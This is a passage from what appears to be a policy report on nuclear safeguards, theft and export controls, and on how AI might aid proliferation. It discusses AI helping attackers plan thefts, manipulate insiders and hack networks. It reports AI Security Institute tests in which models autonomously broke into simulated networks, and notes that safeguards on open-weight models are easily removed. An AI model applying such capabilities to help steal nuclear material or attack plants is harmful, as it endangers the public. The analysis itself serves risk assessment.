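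Syria came closest to finishing a plant unnoticed by inspectors. From about 2001 it built a reactor in the eastern desert near Dair Alzour, with North Korean help, according to the United States. Israel obtained evidence of the project and bombed the building in September 2007, before inspectors knew it existed. They first visited in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the ruins, and found uranium particles that did not match its declared stocks. The IAEA did not conclude until May 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. In August 2026 Syria and the IAEA agreed on practical steps to settle the questions that remain, Syria's state news agency reported (Hadawe, 2026, *Syria, IAEA agree on steps to resolve outstanding safeguards issues*).

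Leads from a war, an exile group and foreign intelligence exposed the programmes in Iraq, Iran and Syria respectively, and sampling then helped to establish what had happened. Inspectors caught the deception first only in North Korea, at a plant they were already visiting. The Additional Protocol changes this record little, since none of the four states had one in force when its programme came to light. Supporters of the protocol can fairly argue that the older cases test a weaker system than the present one, but the states with most to hide have tended to stay outside it.

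### The programmes nobody found

These cases are weak evidence of how often the system succeeds, because they include only programmes that were found. Four discoveries would imply about one undetected programme if inspectors and intelligence agencies together uncover 80 per cent of secret programmes, and four if they uncover half. The cases fit either rate equally well. The concealment times have the same bias, since they leave out any programmes still hidden, which may have been concealed for longer.

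Better evidence comes from countries whose records became available for reasons unrelated to inspection. South Africa disclosed in 1993 that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the NPT. Other governments had long suspected a programme but had not known how far it had gone. In 2003 Libya gave up a secret programme that the IAEA had not detected. By contrast, the search of Iraq after the 2003 invasion confirmed the inspectors' view that the country had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme. These cases are too few to give a detection rate, but they show that inspectors can miss serious activity and can also correctly conclude that there is none.

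The record of nuclear tests also limits how much can have gone unnoticed. North Korea is the only state to have tested a nuclear weapon after joining the NPT, and it did so 14 years after inspectors caught its false declaration. Any other hidden programme has therefore stopped early, stayed small or produced a weapon that its owner has never tested or revealed. This is moderately reassuring about the past, but it is a weaker guide to the future if AI speeds up weapons development, because the system may have succeeded partly by giving governments many years to notice something.

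### From detection to enforcement

Once a violation is discovered, the IAEA's 35-nation Board can declare the state in non-compliance. How long this takes and what it achieves have varied widely.

| State | Exposure | Board's finding of non-compliance | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | June 1991 | July 1991 | Inspectors dismantled the programme under Security Council powers |
| North Korea | Second half of 1992 | April 1993 | A freeze on plutonium production from 1994 to 2002, withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, a nuclear test in 2006 |
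| Iran | August 2002 | September 2005 | UN sanctions from 2006, a deal limiting enrichment in 2015, which the United States left in 2018 |
| Syria | September 2007 | June 2011 | The Security Council took no action |

Iraq is the only clear success, and there enforcement came through military defeat, before detection. In the other cases, the outcome depended on bargaining between governments, five of which can veto a Security Council resolution. North Korea is the most troubling case for anyone relying on early warning. The agency quickly detected the false declaration, used its strongest power and reported the refusal, but North Korea still obtained nuclear weapons.

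### Iran's stockpile in June 2025

The 2015 deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 per cent and gave inspectors unusually wide access. After the United States left the deal, Iran gradually abandoned the limits. In February 2021 it stopped applying both modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the workshops where it made centrifuges. Two months later it began enriching to 60 per cent. Iran still let inspectors into its declared enrichment plants, so they could measure its growing stock of enriched uranium even though they no longer knew how many centrifuges it had.

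The IAEA's last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium. Of this, 9,040.5 kg was in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process as a gas. The table converts the hexafluoride stock into significant quantities. The converted figures are upper limits, because the agency describes each batch as enriched "up to" a given level.

| Enrichment | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235, at most (kg) | Significant quantities, at most |
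|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 440.9 | 264.5 | 10.6 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 | 36.8 | 1.5 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 301.2 | 4.0 |
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 47.8 | 0.6 |

The first row (440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6) is the one that alarms governments. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, gave the Associated Press (2025) a matching figure, saying the stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs, but added that this did not mean Iran had one. Iran would probably enrich the material further first, though most of the enrichment work is already done. The second row counts the material as HEU. If it were enriched to slightly below 20 per cent, the 75 kg threshold would apply and the figure would fall to 0.5.

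Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg stock, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from information such as the plants' past operating records. Those 8 kg contained at most 4.8 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. The agency therefore knew the size of the most sensitive stock far more precisely than it could know the annual losses at a large plutonium plant.

### Losing track of it

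On 9 June 2025 Grossi told the Board that the IAEA could not ignore more than 400 kg of HEU. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities, and Iran declared its new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating.

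On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that the country would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer out of a safeguarded plant (IAEA, 2025). Iran has never told the agency what, if anything, it moved. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

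Inspectors then regained some access. They returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August, and in September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites. Iran declared that agreement dead on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution demanding more information. Even so, by late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged plant at least once, except a power station in early construction that held no nuclear material. Iran kept them out of every plant that had been attacked, including all those that mattered most for the enriched uranium.

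Iran argued that attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi answered that a state cannot make its safeguards duties conditional on the removal of threats. Iran's security concern is understandable, since an inspection report could help an attacker choose what to bomb next. But the agency had offered to discuss special procedures and, for the new Isfahan plant, to examine the design information in Tehran. Iran accepted neither offer.

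On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel launched another war, and inspections stopped again. The only exception before the summer was a visit to Bushehr on 1–3 June. A week later the Board urged Iran to grant access but did not report it to the Security Council (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). An interim US-Iranian peace accord later that month raised hopes, but the two sides interpreted it differently. Grossi said the accord required inspections, two days after an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to allow them (Kelly, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

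In September, 15 months after finding Iran non-compliant, the Board reported it to the Security Council (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Iran blamed the standoff on the United States and Israel (Press TV, *Iran slams IAEA resolution, warns it facilitates ‘ultimate collapse’ of non-proliferation regime*, 2026).

Little had changed by November. According to Reuters, the agency's report of 13 November called its lack of information and access "a matter of serious proliferation concern". When the Board met the following week, Grossi said that the quarter's only inspections had been at Bushehr. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from reaching the bombed sites.

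No inspector has ever seen the Isfahan plant, which combines the problems of undeclared plants and lost access. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in the tunnel network at Isfahan, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* reached a similar judgement. Iran says the plant came under attack, but the agency cannot check this without knowing exactly where the plant is.

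The same tunnels held uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent before the strikes. Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant amount of the 60 per cent uranium was still there. In February, the agency had told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around an entrance. Such images cannot show whether the traffic was for repairs, excavation or removal of the uranium.

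### What it would take to close the books again

Seals, cameras and regular visits had preserved the agency's continuity of knowledge over this uranium. The record now has a gap of more than 17 months, while the goal is to detect a diversion of HEU within one month. Better instruments will not fill the gap, because inspectors cannot reconstruct what happened to the uranium while it was unmonitored.

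Grossi told Kelly that if inspectors return, their first job will be to check whether the agency's seals are intact and whether anything is missing. If the seals are intact, inspectors could establish much of this quickly. Otherwise they will have to find and measure the uranium again. For the accounting equation, they have a very good figure for the beginning inventory but none for receipts or shipments since. Iran might have enriched more uranium at an unknown plant, or moved some away.

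Damage makes this harder. Suppose Iran shows inspectors nine-tenths of its 60 per cent uranium and says the rest was in containers that burst or lie under rubble. The missing 44 kg would contain up to 26.5 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than a significant quantity. The explanation could be true, but the agency might never be able to confirm it.

The loss matters for theft as well as for Iran's own choices. HEU enters the category of greatest concern for theft at 5 kg of uranium-235, and the stock contained up to 53 times that amount. No public evidence shows that anyone has stolen any, and Iran has strong reasons to guard it closely. But while Iran reports nothing, the agency could not tell if some went missing, and a government that lost material in wartime might not want to admit it.

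A conventional bombing campaign interrupted the inspections in Iran, and the government then decided not to let them resume. AI-assisted proliferation played no part. Any estimate of how far safeguards would restrain a state with AI help has to allow for inspectors being absent. War has also interfered with inspections in Ukraine. The EU noted that the agency could not draw its broader conclusion for Ukraine for 2025 because conditions outside the country's control kept inspectors from some declared material, although they found nothing to suggest a proliferation concern.

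### Failure or warning?

Safeguards arguably failed in Iran. Inspectors missed a secret programme for 17 years and were still asking about parts of it two decades later. They also watched Iran accumulate material close to weapons grade, which the NPT does not forbid as long as the state declares it and keeps it in peaceful use. The IAEA now cannot say where that material is. In November 2026, a government would have learned more from its own spies than from the IAEA about whether Iran was moving towards a weapon.

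The case for safeguards is that they exist to warn governments, and in 2025 they did. The agency had published the size and enrichment level of Iran's uranium stock every few months as it grew. Before the strikes, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* used the agency's reports to conclude that Iran was better placed to move quickly towards nuclear weapons, and urged the United States to negotiate limits and intrusive monitoring. Governments had the facts and enough time to choose a response. The agency has also warned them by being open about what it no longer knows.

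The defence is convincing for the declared stockpile up to 13 June 2025. It does not cover the years before 2002, when the first public warning came from exiles. It also offers little for the period since the strikes, because a warning that information is missing does not tell governments how urgent the danger is. The strikes put Iran's known enrichment plants out of action, so a weapon would take longer to build, but they also ended the measurements that would have shown whether Iran was trying to build one. Whether the gain outweighed the loss depends largely on how much of the 440.9 kg survived and who can reach it, and Iran has not told the agency either.

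## Could AI help a group steal nuclear material?

Iran took more than three decades to get from its first centrifuge work to its first 60 per cent enrichment, even with a government's money, laboratories and territory. A terrorist group has much less. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, was rich, employed trained scientists and bought land in Australia to look for uranium, but never came close to enriching any. Even among states, *Fissile material stocks*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, lists only 14 with enrichment plants.

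Some specialists think AI could lower this barrier. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts on behalf of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. Several worried that AI and advanced manufacturing together would make secret enrichment easier, and one pointed out that a single weapon needs far less enrichment than a power reactor needs each year. But the interviewees stressed how hard it is to build and run a weapons enterprise. A group would have to do this on some government's territory without that government noticing. Theft or purchase therefore remains its only realistic route, and any material it buys will usually have been stolen.

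### How much there is to steal

IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) gives start-of-2025 estimates for stocks of separated plutonium and HEU that has not been used in a reactor.

| | HEU (tonnes) | Separated plutonium (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| In weapons or available for them | 1,100 | 140 |
| Not available for weapons | 140 | 430 |
| Total | 1,240 | 570 |
| Of the total, under IAEA safeguards | 4 | 50 |
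| Of the total, under Euratom safeguards in France | 3.8 | 99 |

More than two-thirds of the world's fissile material (the first row) is in military hands and outside IAEA safeguards. Much of the rest is also outside safeguards. The "not available" row includes fuel set aside for naval reactors and surplus military material that governments have promised not to use in weapons. IPFM's safeguarded total also leaves out Britain's 116.8 tonnes of civilian plutonium, the largest such stock. The IAEA safeguards only about 3 per cent of the combined stock, and since June 2025 it has been unable to monitor Iran's part of that.

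These totals are too rough to reveal the theft of a few kilograms, which only the holder's own records could show. IPFM takes its figures for American and British weapon material from official data, and most of those for civilian plutonium from declarations to the IAEA. Its other figures are outside estimates, often with large uncertainties. An error of 1 per cent in the HEU total would be about 12 tonnes, or more than 400 significant quantities if the uranium is 90 per cent enriched.

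More organisations may soon hold plutonium. In May 2025 the United States ended a programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry instead. Companies that take it will have to guard it, but each new site and shipment gives thieves another opportunity.

### Guarding material and removing it

The main treaty on theft is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. The original 1980 version dealt mostly with international transport. An amendment that took effect in 2016 requires parties to protect material they use, store or move within their borders, and to protect nuclear plants against sabotage. Parties hold review conferences, but no inspectorate checks their guards and fences. The Lowy Institute's *Ten years after nuclear security summits* describes existing nuclear security measures as weak. It adds that political attention and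 money are hard to sustain because success means that nothing happens.

The convention divides material into categories by how useful it would be to a thief. Category I, which gets the strictest protection under the *graded approach*, starts at 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in HEU. Category II starts at 500 g of plutonium or 1 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, and Category III covers smaller amounts down to 15 g. Spent fuel from a power reactor is outside Category I and makes a poor target, because anyone who handled it without heavy equipment could receive a lethal dose within minutes, as the Energy for Growth Hub, a research organisation, points out.

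*Defence in depth* means that a thief has to defeat several independent layers of protection. Suppose a store has four layers and an intruder has a one-in-five chance of getting past each. The chance of passing all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. If AI doubled the intruder's chance at every layer, the total would rise to 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent, which is 16 times as high. If AI did so at only two layers, it would be four times the original figure. The numbers are invented, but they show how modest help at each layer could greatly increase the risk, and why it matters which layers AI can affect. The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, which is wrong for an employee who has permission to pass several of them.

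Removing the material avoids this problem and is the most dependable protection against an AI-assisted thief, because it leaves no HEU at the site to steal. Governments have converted many research reactors from HEU to low-enriched fuel and sent the HEU back to the countries that supplied it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Security*, 20 states now have at least 1 kg of weapons-usable material, down from 40 in 2005. The work is unfinished. Germany, for example, still declared 0.42 tonnes of HEU in research reactors for 2024, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

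### What the smuggling record shows

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database holds reports that 145 states submit voluntarily. It listed 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Of these, 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use, 3,147 probably did not, and the intent behind the other 1,120 is unclear. Only 14 per cent of the incidents involved nuclear material. Most seizures of material that could be used in a weapon involved grams, and a few involved kilograms, the last in 1994, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026).

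The database also lists 730 thefts and attempted thefts, and in the past decade nearly 70 per cent of thefts happened during authorised transport. But most of the lost and stolen items were radioactive sources from industry and medicine, so the transport figure is weak evidence about the safety of guarded plutonium shipments. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of earlier events. According to the IAEA (2025), only three of the incidents reported in 2024 were likely to involve trafficking or malicious use.

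More seriously, the database includes only incidents that somebody noticed and a government chose to report. The IAEA does not know how many sales have succeeded. The many amateurs with a few grams in the record could mean either that the trade consists of amateurs or that competent smugglers rarely get caught. The agency says a few cases in the past decade looked better organised and involved people with a history of trafficking.

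Some seizures suggest that more material is missing. Police or border guards seized HEU in Bulgaria in 1999, in Paris in 2001 and in Moldova in 2011, and each time the sellers said it came from a larger cache. The Center for Public Integrity, a US investigative newsroom, reported that experts who had studied the three cases found the claim credible, though nobody has proved it. In 2010, Georgia caught two other smugglers with 18 g of HEU, about a three-hundredth of the Category I threshold. If a large cache exists, better guarding of today's storage sites will not stop someone from buying it.

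Nearly all the thefts that investigators have been able to explain involved insiders, people with authorised access to the site or its secrets. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan wrote that all the explained thefts did. They inferred that insiders were also behind the unexplained cases, because someone had removed bulk material unnoticed. Bunn (2023) changed "all" to "nearly all" in a later chapter in *Insider Threats to Nuclear Security*. In one well-known case, a worker at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, took about 1.5 kg of HEU over several months in 1992. The plant did not know the material was missing until police arrested him.

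Thefts of this kind exploit the measurement error in bulk plants. The rarity of armed attacks is little evidence about the risk of an employee quietly removing material. The Energy for Growth Hub counted 91 attacks on nuclear-related targets between 1970 and 2020, including assassinations and bombings of building sites. None released radiation, which is reassuring about sabotage but not about insider theft.

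### What the nuclear security experts concluded

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation brought AI developers together with nuclear security experts to discuss these risks. Case Lackner and Kara, who wrote the Vienna centre's December 2025 report, describe two virtual meetings, in July and October, and several consultations. The Forum, which funded the work, also mentions in-person workshops in its own summary, published in January 2026. The participants considered how someone might use AI to steal Category I material or sabotage a plant. They left out weaknesses in the AI systems that plants themselves use.

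The Forum named three capabilities that could in theory weaken existing protection:

- **Combining scattered information.** Regulators and operators publish a great deal about civilian plants. In the past, few people had the time or expertise to piece it together, so publication carried less risk.
- **Planning.** A model could help people with little experience to develop and refine a complicated plan.
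- **Manipulating people and systems.** A model could write convincing false messages or produce false data, and it could help someone identify and exploit potential insiders.

Case Lackner and Kara report general agreement that AI would help most with choosing a target and planning. They expect an attacker would probably still need physical access at the highest-risk sites. Both reports conclude that AI is more likely to speed up existing kinds of attack than to create new ones, and the Forum calls AI a possible "accelerant".

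This is expert opinion. The organisers did not compare people with and without AI help, and much of the information that would settle the matter is secret. Some participants doubted that the newest models add much, since older software can also sift large amounts of data. Case Lackner and Kara also conclude that most of the responsibility for reducing the risk will fall on the nuclear sector, which is convenient for their funder, a group of AI companies. But their main reason is sound. A malicious user can easily disable the safeguards on an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, so plants cannot rely on developers to block misuse.

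### What AI models could do to computer networks in 2026

Since those meetings, AI models have become much better at breaking into computers. The UK's AI Security Institute tests them on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed "Cooling Tower", a range no model had completed before. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model was given access at the start.

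On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results for Zero Energy, a harder range. The range's designers had reviewed the network's security and had not planted a way in, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

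Real equipment is still harder for AI models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports testing this slightly older model on real software and hardware. It solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 per cent for its predecessor, but none in the top "elite" category.

These results do not contradict the workshops' conclusion, but they make it less comforting. Breaking into networks is an old kind of attack, which AI mainly makes faster and cheaper for an intelligence service with its own hackers, but a small group that has never had a hacker gains a new ability. The word "accelerant" therefore describes the attacks fairly well but understates how many more people might be able to carry them out. How soon they could do so depends partly on open-weight models, which were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber skills in the institute's 2025 evaluations.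 The AI Security Institute has since found a smaller gap, though it does not know whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps.

The British government's National Risk Register for 2026 covers AI-enhanced cyberattacks on civil nuclear plants and insider threats, according to Pashby (2026), in *UK’s nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats*. Milmo (2026), in *AI-powered malware ‘highly likely’ to be used to hack UK infrastructure*, reported that the National Cyber Security Centre thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. But ransomware gangs want money, and shutting down a company's computers does not give them access to any plutonium it holds.

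### From a hacked network to stolen material

The office network is the most exposed part of a nuclear company, and Zero Energy, a simulated business network, resembles it most closely. An office network may hold staff details, contracts and internal documents. A group that copied them would no longer depend on public information, which could make planning easier and help it find an insider. The break-in would not bring the group physically closer to the material. A well-run company would also have people watching for intruders, and the institute's tests have not yet shown how often the models would succeed against them.

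Accounting records matter mainly after a theft. Altering them does not give a thief any plutonium, but it might delay discovery of the loss until someone next counts or measures the material and compares the result with an independent record. The IAEA holds such a record for material under safeguards, although false data aimed at its inspectors is a separate problem. Military stocks have no such outside check.

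Physical barriers are the least exposed to AI, because walls and armed guards work the same way whether or not an intruder has its help. Alarms, cameras and electronic locks depend on computers, so a cyberattack could weaken them. Plants reduce this risk by *air-gapping* critical control systems, which means keeping them physically separate from other networks. Malicious software can still get across an air gap. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz even though the plant's control computers had no internet connection. But it only damaged equipment, and a thief would still have needed people on site to take any uranium.

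Insiders can do things that software cannot, because they may already be allowed near the material. AI could therefore make the most difference to theft by helping a group find, persuade or deceive an insider. The 2026 cyber tests measured how well models attack computers, so they provide almost no evidence on whether a model could give this kind of help.

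## Do export controls keep the necessary equipment out of reach?

Export controls are meant to make parts for enrichment plants, reactors and reprocessing plants hard to buy. The buyers have been governments, often dealing with private smugglers, because terrorist groups could not run such plants.

### Two lists and many national laws

The NPT's rule on exports does not list the specialised equipment it covers. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under Claude Zangger of Switzerland, to decide what the rule should cover. The Zangger Committee, which grew out of these meetings and now has 39 members, keeps a *trigger list* of items whose export requires safeguards under the treaty.

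In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier governments responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 1975. According to an NSG briefing (2026), the group now has 48 participating governments and two lists of controlled exports. The trigger list covers nuclear material and specialised equipment, while the dual-use list covers industrial goods that also have a nuclear use, such as precision machine tools and high-strength metals. Governments added the dual-use list in 1992, after inspectors found how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its secret nuclear programme.

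The lists depend on technical thresholds, which governments have to keep up to date. In 2025, for example, the NSG lowered the temperature range in its controls on turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by expanding it, to match how operators actually run them. Members can adopt such a change at once or wait for the IAEA to publish the revised lists, which it does every three years. A change agreed in 2023 may therefore not have reached some countries' rules until after April 2026.

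The NSG's guidelines are not legally binding, so only national law can stop a shipment. Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every state to have domestic controls against the spread of nuclear weapons and related materials. A committee reviews what governments report, but each government writes and enforces its own rules. Malaysia, for instance, did not pass a comprehensive export-control law until 2010.

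### From an order to a licence

Suppose a European manufacturer receives an order for a computer-controlled machine tool from a trading company abroad. Most such tools make parts for cars, aircraft or medical implants, but one that is precise enough could also make parts for centrifuges.

The manufacturer makes the first check by comparing the tool's specifications with the national control list. If the tool exceeds the threshold, the firm must apply for a licence. The application names the buyer, the final user and the purpose, and usually includes a declaration signed by the final user.

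Licensing officers then judge whether the order makes sense. They may ask why a small repair shop needs such a precise machine, or why the buyer is using a middleman. They can consult intelligence and the refusals that NSG governments report to one another to stop a buyer from taking a refused order to another country. Under the guidelines, they should refuse a licence if the tool is for a nuclear plant outside safeguards or if the risk of diversion is unacceptable. Otherwise they can approve the sale, often on condition that the user does not resell the tool without permission.

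Customs officers also check shipments at the border, but they mostly compare documents and open few crates. After delivery, the exporting government can inspect the equipment on site if it has the staff and the importing country agrees.

If the tool falls just below the threshold, the manufacturer needs a licence only under a *catch-all clause*. The clause covers unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects that they are for a nuclear weapons programme, or when the government has warned the exporter about the buyer. It closes a large gap in the lists, but only if the exporter or the government already has grounds for suspicion.

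Apart from intelligence and earlier refusals, nearly all the information in this process comes from the buyer. The exporter is usually the first who could notice a problem. In its statement to the 2026 NPT review conference, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) reported that it had held its fourth workshop with industry in April 2024. That is few for a group founded in 1975, though governments also advise their own companies.

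### What Libya bought

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge plans in the 1970s from Urenco, a European enrichment company, and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. He later sold the technology through a network of businessmen and workshops. According to a 2008 IAEA report, he first offered it to Libya in January 1984, but a Libyan official thought the project too demanding for the country. Libya bought some centrifuge information from him between 1989 and 1991 and decided it had overpaid. In 1995 it went back to the network for equipment.

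| Date | What Libya received | What Libya did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type (L-1) and parts for 200 more | Ran the first successful test of one machine by October 2000, but never completed a working group of them |
| 2000–2001 | About 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride | Stored it, and said it used none in tests |
| September 2000 | Two centrifuges of a newer type (L-2) | Ordered 5,000 more, then raised the order to 10,000 |
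| Late 2001 | A precision machine workshop | Intended it to support the centrifuge programme |
| Late 2001 or early 2002 | Documents on weapon design and manufacture | Did no weapons development that the IAEA could find |
| From December 2002 | Large quantities of L-2 parts | Could not complete any machines, because no rotating parts arrived |

Firms and individuals in 13 countries made and shipped the L-2 equipment for the network. Eight of those countries belonged to the NSG at the time: Germany, Italy, Japan, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland and Turkey. Because the work was split among so many countries, no single licensing office could see the whole order. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, described components designed in one country, made in another, shipped through a third and assembled in a fourth, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe,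 Southeast Asia*.

The best-known workshop was Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) in Malaysia. Dawn reported that the company admitted making the parts but said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry. A company representative told the Taipei Times (2004) that up to 30 other Malaysian firms could have made them. If so, losing SCOPE would not have left the network short of manufacturers for those parts.

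### How the network came apart

Intelligence agencies, rather than licensing officers, exposed the trade. According to Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, US and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, but let the network continue until it looked dangerous. The CIA had penetrated the SCOPE factory by August 2003, when five containers of centrifuge parts left Malaysia. Sanger and Bonner's newspaper account describes satellites following the cargo to Dubai, where someone relabelled it "used machinery" and moved it to a German-owned ship, the BBC China.

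On 4 October 2003 the ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy, as RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* recounts. Officials there confiscated the five containers. According to a Malaysian police report that Iran Watch reproduces, the parts were in wooden boxes that still carried SCOPE's logo. Libya renounced its programme on 19 December.

The seizure led to a raid in Johannesburg nearly a year later, which exposed a South African branch of the network. The branch contributed a system designed to operate 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Close surveillance of one shipment had therefore not revealed everything on order.

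Export controls only partly explain why Libya still had no working plant after two decades of effort. A foreign expert worked with Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing a centrifuge that ran. Even with assembled machines from abroad, the Libyans took about three years to test one successfully. They had also bought a uranium conversion plant from a Japanese company through an intermediary in 1986, but never operated it. Controls probably helped by forcing the supply network to use middlemen and scattered workshops, which gave intelligence agencies more chances to find it. But most of the equipment Libya was waiting for would have arrived if those agencies had not intervened.

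North Korea made better use of what it obtained from Pakistan. Montgomery notes that it chose a superior centrifuge design and was probably making the parts at home by 2009. Once a country can make its own parts, export controls can block much less of what it needs. However, North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the centrifuge trade did not make that test happen sooner.

### Can a state build centrifuges without imports?

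The US government was worried about countries building their own centrifuges even before the NPT existed. In 1960 the secretary of state, Christian Herter, and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, John McCone, tried to persuade European allies to put centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls, according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) makes the most direct case that export controls no longer work. R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, argues that nearly all states could make the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. He examined the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and once-secret American and British studies. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors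 from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with the kind of minimal technical and human resources that many developing countries may now have.

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Kemp contrasts it with the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak.

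Kemp concludes that governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons, such as fear of an enemy or a desire for status. He would still keep export controls, because they hinder higher-performance centrifuges and other routes to fissile material. He also thinks they hold back states that run research badly, clearly Libya and possibly Iraq. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, responded largely favourably to the argument in LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, and saw it as a case for rebalancing policy towards states' motives.

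Montgomery uses some of the same evidence to reach a more hopeful conclusion, that the spread of centrifuges was a success for non-proliferation overall. Khan's plans were incomplete and described a design that Urenco had already abandoned. Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, while countries that developed their own simpler machines took two on average. Khan's customers had the same difficulties, and because they all needed the same parts, their orders gave intelligence agencies a pattern to look for. Knowledge of the machines later helped saboteurs damage Iran's plant.

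This is a good reply to the fear that black markets make proliferation easy, but a weaker one to Kemp, because the delays came from buying a foreign design. A competent state might do better by avoiding the black market, and tighter controls could push it to do so. It would then place fewer suspicious orders, and foreign governments would lose one of their best sources of warning. Montgomery acknowledges part of this problem and asks whether allowing some exports may give suppliers more leverage and better chances to monitor or sabotage a programme.

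Kemp's evidence also has limits. His sample includes only countries that started a centrifuge programme, so it leaves out any that never tried because they expected suppliers to refuse them. A country that has developed a working centrifuge must still make many more and keep them running together. Developing centrifuges also does not show that a country intends to build a weapon, since Italy and Sweden both developed them and never built one.

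On balance, export controls delay a weapons programme, and they delay it least when a well-run state is content with simple centrifuges. Two years to design a centrifuge and several more to build a plant is much less than the 17 years that Iran kept its centrifuge work secret. The delay is useful only if other governments notice the programme and act during that time.

### What AI might add to illicit procurement

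Experts have considered the effect of AI on nuclear supply chains, but mostly in relation to counterfeit and sabotaged parts rather than illicit procurement. In January 2025, the Vienna centre that later ran the theft workshops brought together 23 specialists to discuss such parts entering civil nuclear plants. In illicit procurement the buyer deceives the supplier, rather than the other way round, but both crimes depend on false identities and documents, so the findings are still relevant.

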